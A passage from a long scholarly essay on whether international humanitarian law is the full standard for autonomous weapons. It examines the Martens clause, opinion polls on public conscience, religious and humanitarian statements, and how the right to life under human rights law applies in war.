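Ticehurst thinks the principles of humanity add little to existing law, because they prohibit only force that brings no definite military advantage, and the doctrine of military necessity already prohibits that. He quotes Jean Pictet, an authority on humanitarian law, who held that an army should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him. A munition that waited for the tank crew to walk to the barn before destroying their tank would fit that preference. But on Ticehurst's view the principles give the crew almost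 no extra protection, since killing four trained soldiers does bring a military advantage.

### The argument for a ban

Human Rights Watch gives humanity a much wider meaning. In its 2018 report, it argues that humanity requires armies to treat people humanely and to respect their lives and dignity. This takes compassion, which motivates fighters to avoid causing harm, and judgement, which lets them see how to avoid it in a situation nobody foresaw. Fully autonomous weapons, which the report defines as those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, would have neither. Human Rights Watch also cites opinion surveys and statements by experts and governments as evidence that these weapons are contrary to public conscience. It concludes that states should ban their development, production and use.

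Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons would contravene both humanity and conscience, which on the widest reading of the Martens clause would already make them unlawful. But it is more cautious in its conclusion, where it asks for a new treaty and says that *at a minimum* the clause provides factors for states to consider when they assess a new weapon. That minimum is compatible with any of the readings, but it would not make using an autonomous weapon unlawful now.

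The point about compassion is open to question, since a munition programmed to wait could spare the tank crew without feeling anything. Human Rights Watch also relies on an innate human resistance to killing, but the most famous evidence for it, Marshall's figure for how few soldiers fired, is unreliable. The point about judgement is stronger, because designers cannot write a rule for every situation. Its strength depends on how well machines can handle unfamiliar situations, and machines have improved greatly at this since 2018.

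Human Rights Watch says that even a weapon that protected life adequately could not respect dignity, because it could not understand the value of the life it was taking. If that is right, no change in the munition's behaviour would answer the objection. Like Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about choice, the argument from dignity is an objection to using the weapon at all, so it adds no further reason that the munition's behaviour must track.

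Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* uses the Martens clause to assess the Holy See's call for a ban, drawing on the Church's doctrinal teaching as well as its diplomatic statements. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing on the ICRC's law blog in 2017, argued that the clause could make autonomous weapons illegal under existing law if its widest reading is correct and the weapons really are contrary to humanity and public conscience. He did not claim to have proved either condition. He suggested that public conscience means the conclusions of open, inclusive debate rather than a count of opinions, and that this would make it definite enough to serve as a source of law. He was less confident about humanity, noting that in humanitarian law the term roughly refers to distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of evil means, which the specific rules already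 largely include.

### When is a case "not covered"?

The 1977 clause applies only in cases that no treaty covers. Critics of the argument for a ban, such as Schmitt and Thurnher in 2013, reply that treaties already cover autonomous weapons. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern every attack, whatever the weapon. The critics add that treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons may also apply to some designs.

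The nuclear weapons opinion supports them. The court said that humanitarian law applies to weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future". In a dissent reproduced by LASG, Judge Schwebel agreed that the fundamental principles of the law apply to weapons invented after them, and he cited the Martens clause as evidence. If he was right, the clause helps to fill the gap that Human Rights Watch wants it to fill.

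Human Rights Watch answers that these rules apply only in general terms. Those who drafted the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a machine that decides for itself when to use force, so no treaty deals with it specifically.

Both sides rely too heavily on the word "covered". If a general rule is always enough, then distinction covers every attack and the clause can never apply to one. That is hard to reconcile with the court's remark that the clause has been effective in dealing with new military technology. If only a specific rule is enough, then every new weapon, even a slightly lighter rifle, is not covered until states write a treaty about it.

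The rules cover whom the munition may attack in much more detail than whether a machine may select the target without a person's approval. States have not agreed on a treaty rule on how closely a person must be involved. The Martens clause could therefore bear on the use of an autonomous weapon even where it adds nothing on whether a particular target may be attacked. This fits Human Rights Watch's argument about dignity, which concerns who or what decides to kill.

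It also limits what the clause can do for the tank crew. The 1977 treaty already settles whom an army may attack, so it is hard to argue that states overlooked unhurt enemy soldiers repairing their tank. One could argue that an attack is still "not covered" if the law merely fails to forbid it. Switzerland made a similar argument in a 2017 paper for the states' expert group on autonomous weapons, saying that conduct no rule explicitly prohibits may still be unlawful if it runs counter to the clause. But a rule that makes combatants lawful targets does more than fail to forbid attacks on them, and the clause gives judges no obvious power to override it.

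The ICRC's 2006 guide to reviewing new weapons applies the clause in a similar way. It says that a weapon not covered by existing rules would violate the clause if the weapon in itself contravenes humanity or public conscience. A reviewer following the guide would have to look beyond the specific rules, but only after concluding that they did not cover the weapon. By 2018 the ICRC acknowledged a debate about whether the clause is a binding test or an ethical guideline.

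### A law that refers beyond itself

The Martens clause appears in the treaties, and the International Court of Justice also regards it as customary law, so it is a rule of humanitarian law. On the widest reading, it also makes people answerable to standards that the rest of humanitarian law doesn't spell out. A defender of the exhaustiveness claim could welcome this reading, because it would place humanity and conscience inside the law. A critic could cite the clause as evidence, from within the law itself, that humanitarian law is not the outermost standard.

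Rob's analysis helps explain how both views can seem right. Lawyers distinguish primary norms, which tell people how to behave, from secondary norms, which concern how to find, make or interpret primary ones. "Do not attack civilians" is a primary norm. Rob argues in Articles of War that the Martens clause is secondary on every reading, because it is always about which rules apply, how to interpret them or where they come from. Some scholars treat it as a direct minimum standard of conduct, but Rob finds that they seldom say what the standard requires beyond existing rules. She therefore thinks the ICRC should not add the clause to the list of rules in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law.

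If she is right, a munition cannot track the Martens clause the way it tracks the rule against attacking civilians. It can only track whatever principles the clause makes binding, and it is unclear whether those principles are part of humanitarian law.

Suppose a town's building code has detailed rules about stairs and wiring, and requires builders to follow good engineering practice where it has no rule. In one sense the code contains everything a builder has to consider, since a builder who ignores good practice breaks the code. But nobody could learn good practice by reading the code, and good practice would change as engineers learned from failures, even if the text stayed the same.

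Some legal philosophers hold that when a law refers to a moral standard, the standard becomes part of the law. Raz rejected that view and compared such references to a court applying foreign law. An English judge may have to decide a contract dispute under French law, but that does not make French law part of English law. On his view, the Martens clause would make humanity and conscience legally binding while leaving them outside humanitarian law, so the exhaustiveness claim would be false.

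The defender can choose the other view and count both standards as part of the law. This keeps the claim as worded but gives up most of the reasons for believing it. Schmitt argued that states had already balanced humanity against necessity, but the clause, read broadly, leaves some of that balancing still to be done. Engineers wanted rules that a lawyer could read and a tester could check. Belligerent equality seemed to favour a written law that enemies share, but enemies may not share a conscience. The argument from Raz's theory of authority is weakened most, because it depended on the law relieving people of weighing the reasons behind it, and the clause makes them consider what humanity requires.

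Under this version of the exhaustiveness claim, humanitarian law contains every relevant reason, but a commander would have to look outside its treaties and customary rules to find out what some of those reasons are. The claim then no longer supports stopping at humanitarian law in any useful sense. So the Martens clause, on its widest reading, defeats the claim that the law's own rules are enough, even if a defender can stretch the word "contains" and still say that humanitarian law contains every reason.

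Even a broad reading of the Martens clause would not make it completely true that humanitarian law is the outermost standard for autonomous weapons. The clause brings in humanity and conscience only where no treaty covers the case. If the treaties cover the attack on the men repairing their tank by making them lawful targets, and the men's lives are still a reason for the munition to wait, then that reason lies outside the law.

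The two narrower readings are consistent with the exhaustiveness claim but don't support it. If the clause means only that custom still applies, treaty and custom together could still leave out something that matters. There could also be too few rules even if the clause is a method for interpreting the vague ones. The 1899 preamble counts a little against the claim, because it denies that a commander may do as he likes in cases the regulations don't cover. The defender can answer that the delegates thought only their list of *rules* was incomplete, and that later rules might protect people for the same reasons as the old ones.

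## What does public conscience say about autonomous weapons, and how would anyone know?

Judge Shahabuddeen thought a court could determine, as a question of fact, what public conscience accepts. A commander or engineer who wanted to respect public conscience would have to determine this too, whatever the legal force of the Martens clause, and would first need to know what counts as evidence.

### Opinion and conscience

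People hold many opinions without feeling any duty about them. A taxpayer might oppose the munition at the river crossing because it costs too much. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose account Human Rights Watch follows, says that conscience means "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". De Carvalho (2020) reports in *Of Killer Robots and Dictates of Public Conscience* that Asaro therefore denies that public conscience is the same as public opinion, though he accepts that surveys can help to show which way public conscience leans. He would also look at public debate, scholarship, art and collective action, through which a society works out what it thinks is right. Sparrow similarly suggests that public conscience is what open, inclusive debate would conclude.

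This distinction helps with the enraged public that wanted the munition to hit the families' trucks. Most people who want revenge after a bombing would not, after thinking it over, call it a duty. But some would, so a sense of duty can't be enough by itself. Theodor Meron counted the views of both governments and their people as part of public conscience, partly because each can act as a check when the other holds immoral views.

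A poll is indirect and inconclusive evidence of public conscience. It is better evidence if the respondents were thinking about right and wrong, had time to reflect, and understood what the pollster was asking about.

### What pollsters have found

The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran one of the earliest surveys in June 2013, using a YouGov online sample of 1,000 Americans. The survey described the weapons as "completely autonomous", calling them either "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots", and 55% of respondents opposed the trend towards using them. Human Rights Watch highlights that 73% of active-duty military respondents were opposed. However, a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only a handful of active-duty personnel, so this figure means little unless Carpenter recruited more of them.

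In January 2017, the market research company Ipsos told about 11,500 people in many countries that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons, and asked how they felt about the use of these weapons. Of those surveyed, 56% were opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to ‘Killer Robots’* (2019) reports a nearly identical survey from December 2018, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for. Across 26 countries, 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. A third survey at the end of 2020 found 62% opposed. Campaigners took the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that attitudes were hardening, but Ipsos had also changed the set of countries.

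Most of the newest polls cover only the United States. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report on a 2025 Gallup survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, questioned 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels. ITIF, a technology think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults, reported in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, covers a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults, and ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) reports answers from 2,200 people. The exception is an online poll of 10,300 people in five Western countries for the news outlet Politico. Kommersant's *Politico* gives some of the results.

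| Date | Source | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vigers and Lall | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% against, 39% for |
| July–August 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | The US working for a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 74% for |
| February 2026 | Kommersant | Governments allowing AI to make life-and-death decisions in battle, even if this is less transparent | For: 33% in Germany, 26% in Britain, France, the US and Canada |
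| February 2026 | ITIF | A human always making the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% for |
| March 2026 | Birnbaum | The military using AI to select targets | Slight majority against, 36% for |
| March 2026 | ARI | Safeguards to prevent the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons | 66% for |

These questions are about different things. Software can select a target and still leave the decision to attack to a person, so someone could oppose AI target selection for reasons that have little to do with autonomous weapons. ARI's question combines weapons with domestic surveillance, so nobody can tell which one a respondent had in mind.

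Wording also seems to matter a great deal. In ITIF's survey, 79% of Americans wanted a human always to make the final decision. In the Politico poll the same month, the share who wanted humans rather than machines to decide ranged from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain, with the United States in between. The gap between the two American results is too large to be explained by a change in opinion within a few weeks.

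The Maryland survey is the closest to what Asaro and Sparrow have in mind, because respondents read arguments on both sides before they answered. Most found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties, but 74% still favoured a ban. That result deserves more weight than a quick answer on the telephone, though reading a page of arguments on one's own is much less than a public debate.

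### What changes people's answers

Gallup also asked what the United States should do if other nations developed autonomous weapons first. Support for developing them rose from 39% to 53%, and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare* (West, 2018) had reported a similar shift among 2,000 American internet users. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so, and opposition fell from 39% to 25%, a drop of about a third, as in the Gallup survey.

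A sense of duty doesn't usually change with the enemy's behaviour. People who believe torture is wrong, for example, seldom come to favour it because the enemy has started torturing. The shift therefore suggests that many opponents were expressing a preference, and that perhaps only the 32% who stayed opposed in Gallup's survey were expressing something like conscience.

That may be too harsh, since someone could think it wrong to use such a weapon but acceptable to develop one as a deterrent. Americans may also want nobody to have autonomous weapons, but not want to be the only ones without them. This would explain how 74% could favour a treaty, which would bind rivals too, while 53% would build the weapons if rivals did. That position is consistent, and many people have thought the same way about nuclear weapons.

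Asking the same people two questions in a row is a weak test, because they can guess from the second question that the pollster expects their answer to change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz avoided this problem in 2016 by running experiments that randomly assigned Americans to read different scenarios. They were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. Horowitz concluded that people should be modest about claiming to know what the public thinks of a weapon it has never seen.

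But his experiments can't show which answer expresses conscience, because no version of the question is neutral. A question with no context leaves out facts that a thoughtful person would want to know, and one that mentions a threat may produce fear instead of reflection.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons suspect that public opposition comes from watching too many films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that people who had seen more frightening films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but that reminding people of such films made little difference overall. The first finding is only a correlation, so it does not show that the films caused the opposition. Even if they did, that would not discredit that opposition. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery, and they were right to be persuaded. Asaro includes art among the ways that a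 society forms its conscience.

In 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka gave Americans descriptions of military strikes that killed civilians, varying how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon, the less people approved of the strike, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. In 2024, the same team found that attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed an autonomous weapon would make more mistakes than one with a human operator. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more opposed.

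If most opposition to autonomous weapons comes from fear that they will kill civilians by mistake, public conscience adds little to humanitarian law, which already requires attackers to protect civilians from such mistakes. Public conscience would give a further reason against these weapons only if people objected to machines killing even lawful targets.

When Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons in its 2018 survey what concerned them most, 66% said that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". That was about 40% of everyone surveyed. Opponents could pick more than one concern, and 54% chose the weapons' lack of accountability. People who choose reasons from a list may also pick the one that sounds best.

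ITIF's respondents were also thinking about performance. Three-quarters said that AI was "not yet" reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, so the poll doesn't show what they would think if it became reliable. Even then, some people might want a human involved for reasons unrelated to killing. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read medical scans if AI were more accurate than a human, 81% still wanted both. They may have distrusted the AI, or sensibly thought that two readers would catch more than one.

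### Scientists, churches and humanitarian bodies

Human Rights Watch thinks polls alone are not enough to establish the public conscience, and gives more weight to people who have considered the matter at length. In 2014, more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners signed a declaration calling research on autonomous weapons "unconscionable", and over 160 religious leaders, including Buddhists, Muslims, Jews and Christians, signed one calling the weapons an affront to human dignity. By June 2018, more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter asking for a ban.

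These statements come closer than polls to conscience as Asaro defines it, since the signatories had usually reflected and often described a duty. But their reasons differ. In 2013 more than 270 experts called for a ban partly because there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately. That reason weakens as machines improve. The 2015 letter was mainly about an arms race that would make autonomous weapons as common as Kalashnikov rifles, which is a reason for governments to agree on limits but not a reason to spare anyone in a particular attack. Only some declarations make an unconditional moral claim, such as the 2018 pledge's claim that nobody should ever delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life.

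A declaration also shows who signed it but not how many people read it and refused to sign. Such commitments can change as quickly as opinion does. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.

The agreement among religious leaders is more impressive because their traditions disagree about so much else. The Catholic Church has explained its reasons most fully. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that the decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). In October 2026, according to UNN's *"Machines are tools": Pope Leo calls for AI disarmament*, he asked states to take concrete steps towards a ban.

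The following month, the Holy See submitted a position paper to the states' review conference in Geneva. Payne, in *Autonomous Weapons Lead To ‘Even More Inhumane Conduct’ In War*, quotes its central argument, that machines "can make only calculations" while moral judgement involves conscience and recognizing others as people. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, the Holy See holds that complying with humanitarian law is indispensable but not sufficient, because compliance leaves open the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. The Holy See adds, citing the Martens clause, that conduct no rule expressly forbids can still be contrary to public conscience.

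This is a clear denial that humanitarian law is enough. But the "prior question" is whether to launch the munition, so the paper's main argument, like the argument from dignity, adds nothing to the reasons the munition must track in flight.

The Holy See also wants to ban weapons that select human beings as targets, which comes closer to guiding behaviour. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, the Jesuit humanitarian worker Owuamanam (2026) also calls for a ban on weapons designed to target people and strict limits on the rest. A designer could follow this distinction by loading target profiles for vehicles and never for people. It is less clear how the distinction applies to a tank with four men inside it, or to the same men standing next to it.

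Humanitarian organizations are more cautious. In 2017, the ICRC spoke of "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons that put force beyond human control. But it doesn't seek to outlaw every autonomous weapon, only to stop armies from using those it considers least acceptable. So even people who have thought hard about these weapons agree more on the need for human control than on which weapons are wrong.

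### Could a weapon follow public conscience?

To track public conscience, a weapon would have to behave differently if public conscience were different. Tracking applies to the whole system of people and machines, not just the munition. A government could listen to public debate, then change the target profiles or withdraw the weapon. The response would be slow, but states also respond slowly to new treaties.

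The government would have to decide whose conscience to follow. In the 2017 Ipsos survey, 69% of Russians opposed the use of autonomous weapons, while 60% of Indians favoured it. The public of the country that launches the munition has a special claim because the army kills in its name. The villagers and the enemy soldiers have a different claim because they may die. The Martens clause does not seem to single out either group, and Shahabuddeen looked to the international community as a whole.

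Meron's two groups, governments and the governed, can also disagree. In the 2018 survey, 74% of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons, but their government had said a month earlier that it would not support negotiating a treaty. Russia's government took the same position, even though Ipsos had found high opposition there in 2017. Counting both groups is a useful check against the prejudices of either, but it doesn't settle what the public conscience is when they disagree.

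Public opinion also changes over time. In the Maryland surveys, support for a ban fell from 81% in March 2024 to 74% in the summer of 2025. A munition may stay in service for decades, so its behaviour could reasonably reflect only convictions that had lasted for years and survived argument. Convictions that depend on how well the weapons perform would be harder to deal with. If people accept autonomous weapons only when they make fewer mistakes than soldiers, someone has to find out whether they do, and a public vote can't settle that.

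Nobody has settled how much public agreement is enough. De Carvalho notes that the International Court of Justice did not base its nuclear weapons opinion on conscience, despite plenty of evidence of public feeling against those weapons. He therefore doubts that an argument from conscience against autonomous weapons would succeed there soon. A bare majority across the surveyed countries would be a weak basis for binding everyone. In 2017, support for autonomous weapons among those countries was highest in India and second highest in China, which together have about a third of the world's people. An average weighted by population would have looked quite different.

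How much agreement is needed depends on what it is meant to prove. A government that wants to impose a rule on others should have broad support across regions and alliances. But a moral reason can exist when hardly anyone recognizes it. Slavery was wrong even when only a small minority opposed it. Public conscience is therefore better understood as evidence of moral reasons than as their source. The main exception is that citizens may be entitled to forbid their own army from doing things on their behalf that are not otherwise wrong.

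This evidence suggests that many people in many countries want a human to decide when to kill, though much of that preference depends on what rivals do and how well the machines perform. It doesn't show that most people think autonomous weapons are wrong in all circumstances.

It also does not settle how a weapon should treat any particular target. The polls and most of the declarations are about whole types of weapon, and people can judge a type without knowing whom it will hit. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, partly because of the Martens clause, and the objection to those weapons does not depend on who is hit. If conscience condemns autonomous weapons as a type, it condemns the strike on the tank in the ditch whether the crew are beside the tank or asleep in the barn. The fixed-verdict test would then show no difference between the two cases.

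Orwell's conscience, by contrast, responded to one man in front of him. The public can't be in the trench, but it could consider such cases beforehand. Researchers could describe the disabled tank to people in several countries, tell them that the law permits the strike, and vary only where the crew are and how much the brigade would lose by waiting. They could let people discuss the case before answering. If most still thought that the munition should wait for the crew to leave, engineers would have something definite to program, though the reason to wait would be the four men's lives rather than the survey result.

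## Does human rights law add reasons that humanitarian law leaves out?

The four men beside the tank also have a legal right to life, which belongs to soldiers as well as civilians. If that right provides a reason to delay the munition's strike, that reason binds states regardless of what the public thinks or what the Martens clause means.

The main global text on the right to life is article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Its first paragraph, which the International Court of Justice (1996) quoted in its nuclear weapons opinion, recognizes that every human being has an inherent right to life, requires the law to protect that right, and provides that no one "shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life". States may not suspend this right even in wartime, but it forbids only *arbitrary* killing.

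The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains what "arbitrary" means. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant, and its comments carry weight but do not bind states. In its view, a killing can comply with a country's own law and still be arbitrary, for example if it was unjust, unnecessary or disproportionate. Police may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat, so they may not shoot an escaping convict who endangers nobody.

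The police standard would make it unlawful to kill the tank crew while they work in the ditch, because they threaten nobody at that moment, but humanitarian law permits the munition's strike. Human rights law therefore adds a reason against the strike only if humanitarian law does not fully settle which killings in war are "arbitrary".

### Two meanings of lex specialis

Some states told the International Court of Justice in 1996 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights was meant for peacetime. The court disagreed, holding that the Covenant's ban on arbitrary killing also applies in hostilities. But it said that the test of what is arbitrary in hostilities comes from the law of armed conflict, which is the *lex specialis*, or more specific law.

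Lawyers use this principle in two ways. In displacement, the specific law replaces the general one. In interpretation, the general law still applies, and the specific law determines what the general law's vague terms mean. Suppose a country bans dangerous driving, and its motor-racing association has its own rules. If the racing rules displace the ban, the ban doesn't apply on the track. If they only define what counts as dangerous there, the ban still applies, but someone who drives at 300 km/h within the racing rules isn't driving dangerously. Either way, a sober driver who follows the racing rules doesn't break the ban. But if the racing rules don't cover alcohol, a drunk driver can break the ban only if it still applies on the track.

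The 1996 opinion used humanitarian law to interpret the right to life, not to displace it, but the result for the tank crew is the same. If humanitarian law permits the strike and also defines "arbitrary", the strike isn't arbitrary, and the right to life provides no reason to delay it. On this view, human rights law can add reasons only where humanitarian law has a gap.

The court returned to the subject in 2004, in an opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank. It said that some rights are matters only of humanitarian law, others only of human rights law, and others of both, but it still called humanitarian law the lex specialis. In 2005, ruling on Uganda's military intervention in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it repeated the three categories but left out that phrase. The extracts in the ICRC's casebook show why the omission had no practical effect. Ugandan troops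 had killed and tortured civilians, which violated both article 6 and humanitarian law, so the court didn't have to decide what happens when a killing violates only one of them.

### The question the European Court has left open

The European Convention on Human Rights is harder to reconcile with war because its article 2 lacks the flexible word "arbitrary" and allows lethal force only when "absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and putting down a riot or insurrection. These purposes do not include destroying an enemy tank. Article 15 lets a state derogate from (formally suspend) some of its obligations in wartime, but it can derogate from the right to life only for deaths from "lawful acts of war". In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights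 recorded a submission by the Human Rights Law Centre, an intervener, that no state had ever used this exception.

The court had faced a similar difficulty over detention. British troops captured Tarek Hassan in Iraq in 2003 and held him in a military camp. Article 5 of the Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention. According to the case summary on the legal database BAILII, wartime internment fits none of them, and Britain had not derogated. Britain argued that humanitarian law displaced the Convention during active hostilities. In *Hassan v. The United Kingdom (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, Stubbins Bates (2017) considers the court's 2014 rejection of that argument significant. But the court interpreted the Convention in parallel with humanitarian law and so found no violation in Hassan's capture and detention, the UK Human Rights Blog (2014) reports.

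If the European Court of Human Rights treated article 2 in the same way, it would add lawful acts of war to the list of permitted killings, and a strike that complied with humanitarian law would not violate the right to life. The Human Rights Law Centre suggested this approach, but the court has so far avoided the question. In 2021, in a case about the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, it held that it had no jurisdiction over the active phase of hostilities, which took place in a "context of chaos". In July 2025 it went much further, saying that humanitarian law never completely excludes the Convention's guarantees and that it would itself assess compliance with humanitarian law where necessary. It also accepted that without a derogation the two might be impossible to reconcile.

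One part of the 2025 case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The launcher's radar could identify only its own side's military aircraft as a "friend" and marked every other aircraft, including airliners, as a "foe". The launcher wasn't an autonomous weapon, since a crew fired the missile, most likely believing that the target was a military aircraft. But the case is a clear example of a failure to track, because the crew needed to distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones and the radar couldn't do so.

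The court held that using the launcher without other means of identifying targets violated humanitarian law's rules on distinction and precautions. Because the attack was unlawful under humanitarian law, no conflict with article 2 arose, and the court found a violation of the right to life. It found a second violation because Russia had done nothing to reduce an obvious danger to civilian flights. Russia could have closed its own airspace near the border, warned airlines, or put the launcher's crew in touch with air traffic controllers. The court considered this duty consistent with the precautions that humanitarian law requires, so the ruling placed no requirements on the launcher beyond those of humanitarian law.

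Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, points out that the court also limited its review of Russia's other military attacks to those that Ukraine said had violated humanitarian law. So nobody knows how the court would treat a killing that humanitarian law permits but article 2 does not. A literal reading of article 2 would protect the tank crew, but it would also make many ordinary killings in battle unlawful. The court will probably look for a way around that result, and a state at war could avoid it by derogating from the article.

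### Lawful killings that may still be arbitrary

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed the same problem under the Covenant, saying that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary". A defender of the exhaustiveness claim could accept most of that, but "in general" allows for exceptions, and the same general comment contains two.

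Human rights law adds an objection to aggression. The committee says that a state engaged in aggression violates article 6, which protects the right to life, whenever the aggression causes deaths. An invader would therefore violate that right if its munition killed defending soldiers, even if every strike complied with humanitarian law. Like Jeff McMahan's view of soldiers who fight for an unjust cause, this gives the invader a reason not to launch the munition, but no reason to spare one tank rather than another. The Human Rights Law Centre warned the European Court against adopting a similar rule, because the court would have to decide which side was the aggressor. The court did not address the point because neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had raised it.

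The other exception is discrimination, since the committee considers any killing based on it arbitrary. Suppose the enemy army recruits from two ethnic groups, and a commander who hates one of them orders the munition to hit only vehicles from that group's regiments. Every vehicle is a military objective, and no civilians are nearby. Humanitarian law bans discrimination mainly in how armies treat civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and has no specific rule about which lawful targets to attack first. Under the committee's rule, the munition would have to hold fire even though humanitarian law allowed the strike and the commander ordered it, which is the kind of case a critic of the exhaustiveness claim needs.

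An autonomous weapon can also be discriminatory by accident. Human Rights Watch (2025) warns that developers' biases could influence how such a weapon makes decisions. A munition that recognized fighters from one ethnic group more reliably than others might kill more fighters from that group without anyone intending it.

The defender might reply that humanitarian law already includes this reason because its ban on discrimination is broad enough to cover the choice of targets. That may be right, but it stretches rules that states wrote mainly to protect people who are out of the fight. The defender might instead leave a hateful order to criminal law, but would then concede that law beyond humanitarian law applies to the munition. The example is unusual because the munition would have to ignore a fact, whereas most reasons for sparing someone require it to detect one.

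The committee also addressed autonomous weapons by name, in paragraph 65. It said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life, including who would be legally responsible for their use. It said states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it is established that their use conforms with article 6 and other relevant international law. This places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but doesn't specify what the weapon must do to conform. If killings that comply with humanitarian law are generally not arbitrary, a munition whose use reliably complies with that law already meets most of what article 6 requires.

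The committee says that states should generally disclose their criteria for attacking people or objects, how they identify targets, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. An autonomous weapon's target profile is one of those criteria. Armies would resist publishing it, because an enemy who knew the profile could disguise its vehicles. The duty falls on governments, not the weapon, but officials who expect to defend a profile in public may write it more carefully.

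### Governments that reject human rights law in war

Some governments deny that human rights treaties apply to their wars. According to the 2004 opinion circulated by the United Nations, Israel argued that these treaties protect citizens from their own governments in peacetime, while humanitarian law protects people in conflicts such as the one in the West Bank and Gaza. Israel also denied that the Covenant applies outside Israeli territory. The United States has long taken the same position about its own obligations abroad.

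Part of the difficulty is the Covenant's wording. A state must ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which could mean people who meet both conditions or either one. The International Court of Justice chose the wider reading. It found from the drafting history that states had not meant to escape their obligations when they exercised jurisdiction abroad.

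The court was considering a long occupation in which Israel controlled the territory. A munition over the eastern road doesn't give the brigade that kind of control over the people below. The UN Human Rights Committee would protect them anyway, because it extends the right to life to anyone whose life a state's military activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". This test is much broader than control of territory, and governments that reject the court's reading will reject this one too.

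These denials weaken human rights law as a standard that both armies share, though they don't prove it irrelevant, because a government can be wrong about its own obligations. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Ukraine must still answer to the European Court for its army's conduct, but Russia answers only for what its army did before it left. Enemies may therefore be bound by the same humanitarian law but have different human rights obligations.

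### Could human rights law be the more specific law?

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that hardly anyone has applied human rights law to targeting decisions, but they propose an exception for meaningful human control. They had first looked for a basis in humanitarian law's principle of humanity, which they think offers some support. The risk is that if one side can derive new duties from broad principles, the other can appeal just as broadly to military necessity, for example to justify withholding consent to relief operations. They therefore turn to human rights law, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

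1. Which law is more specific depends on the issue, so humanitarian law isn't the lex specialis for everything that happens in war.
2. Scholars already give human rights law priority on wartime issues that humanitarian law barely mentions, such as privacy and data protection.
3. Humanitarian law neither requires nor rejects meaningful human control, because the states that codified it did not anticipate the issue.
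4. Human rights law does support such control, because the right to life includes a life with dignity, and dignity requires that someone be able to choose not to kill.
5. Human rights law is therefore the more specific law on this issue, and humanitarian law's silence means that the two don't conflict.
6. States must keep meaningful human control even over weapons that comply with humanitarian law.

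The first two steps are persuasive, and they resemble the case of the drunk racing driver, where the general law fills a gap in the specific one. The third step is less persuasive because, although states didn't foresee today's AI when they wrote the modern treaties, they already knew about weapons that go off without a human decision at the moment of the explosion. Mines, which the ICRC counts among autonomous weapons, had long been killing people this way. States restricted mines in 1980, and many banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but they didn't require a person to approve each explosion.

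The fourth step is the weakest. Human rights law has fairly detailed privacy standards for collecting and using data, but on human control of weapons it has only a general idea of dignity and a paragraph that raises questions without answering them. It is odd to call such a general standard the more specific law. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that the general comment at least mentions autonomous weapons, which the main treaties of humanitarian law do not, but a non-binding comment is a weak basis for a duty that states have not accepted.

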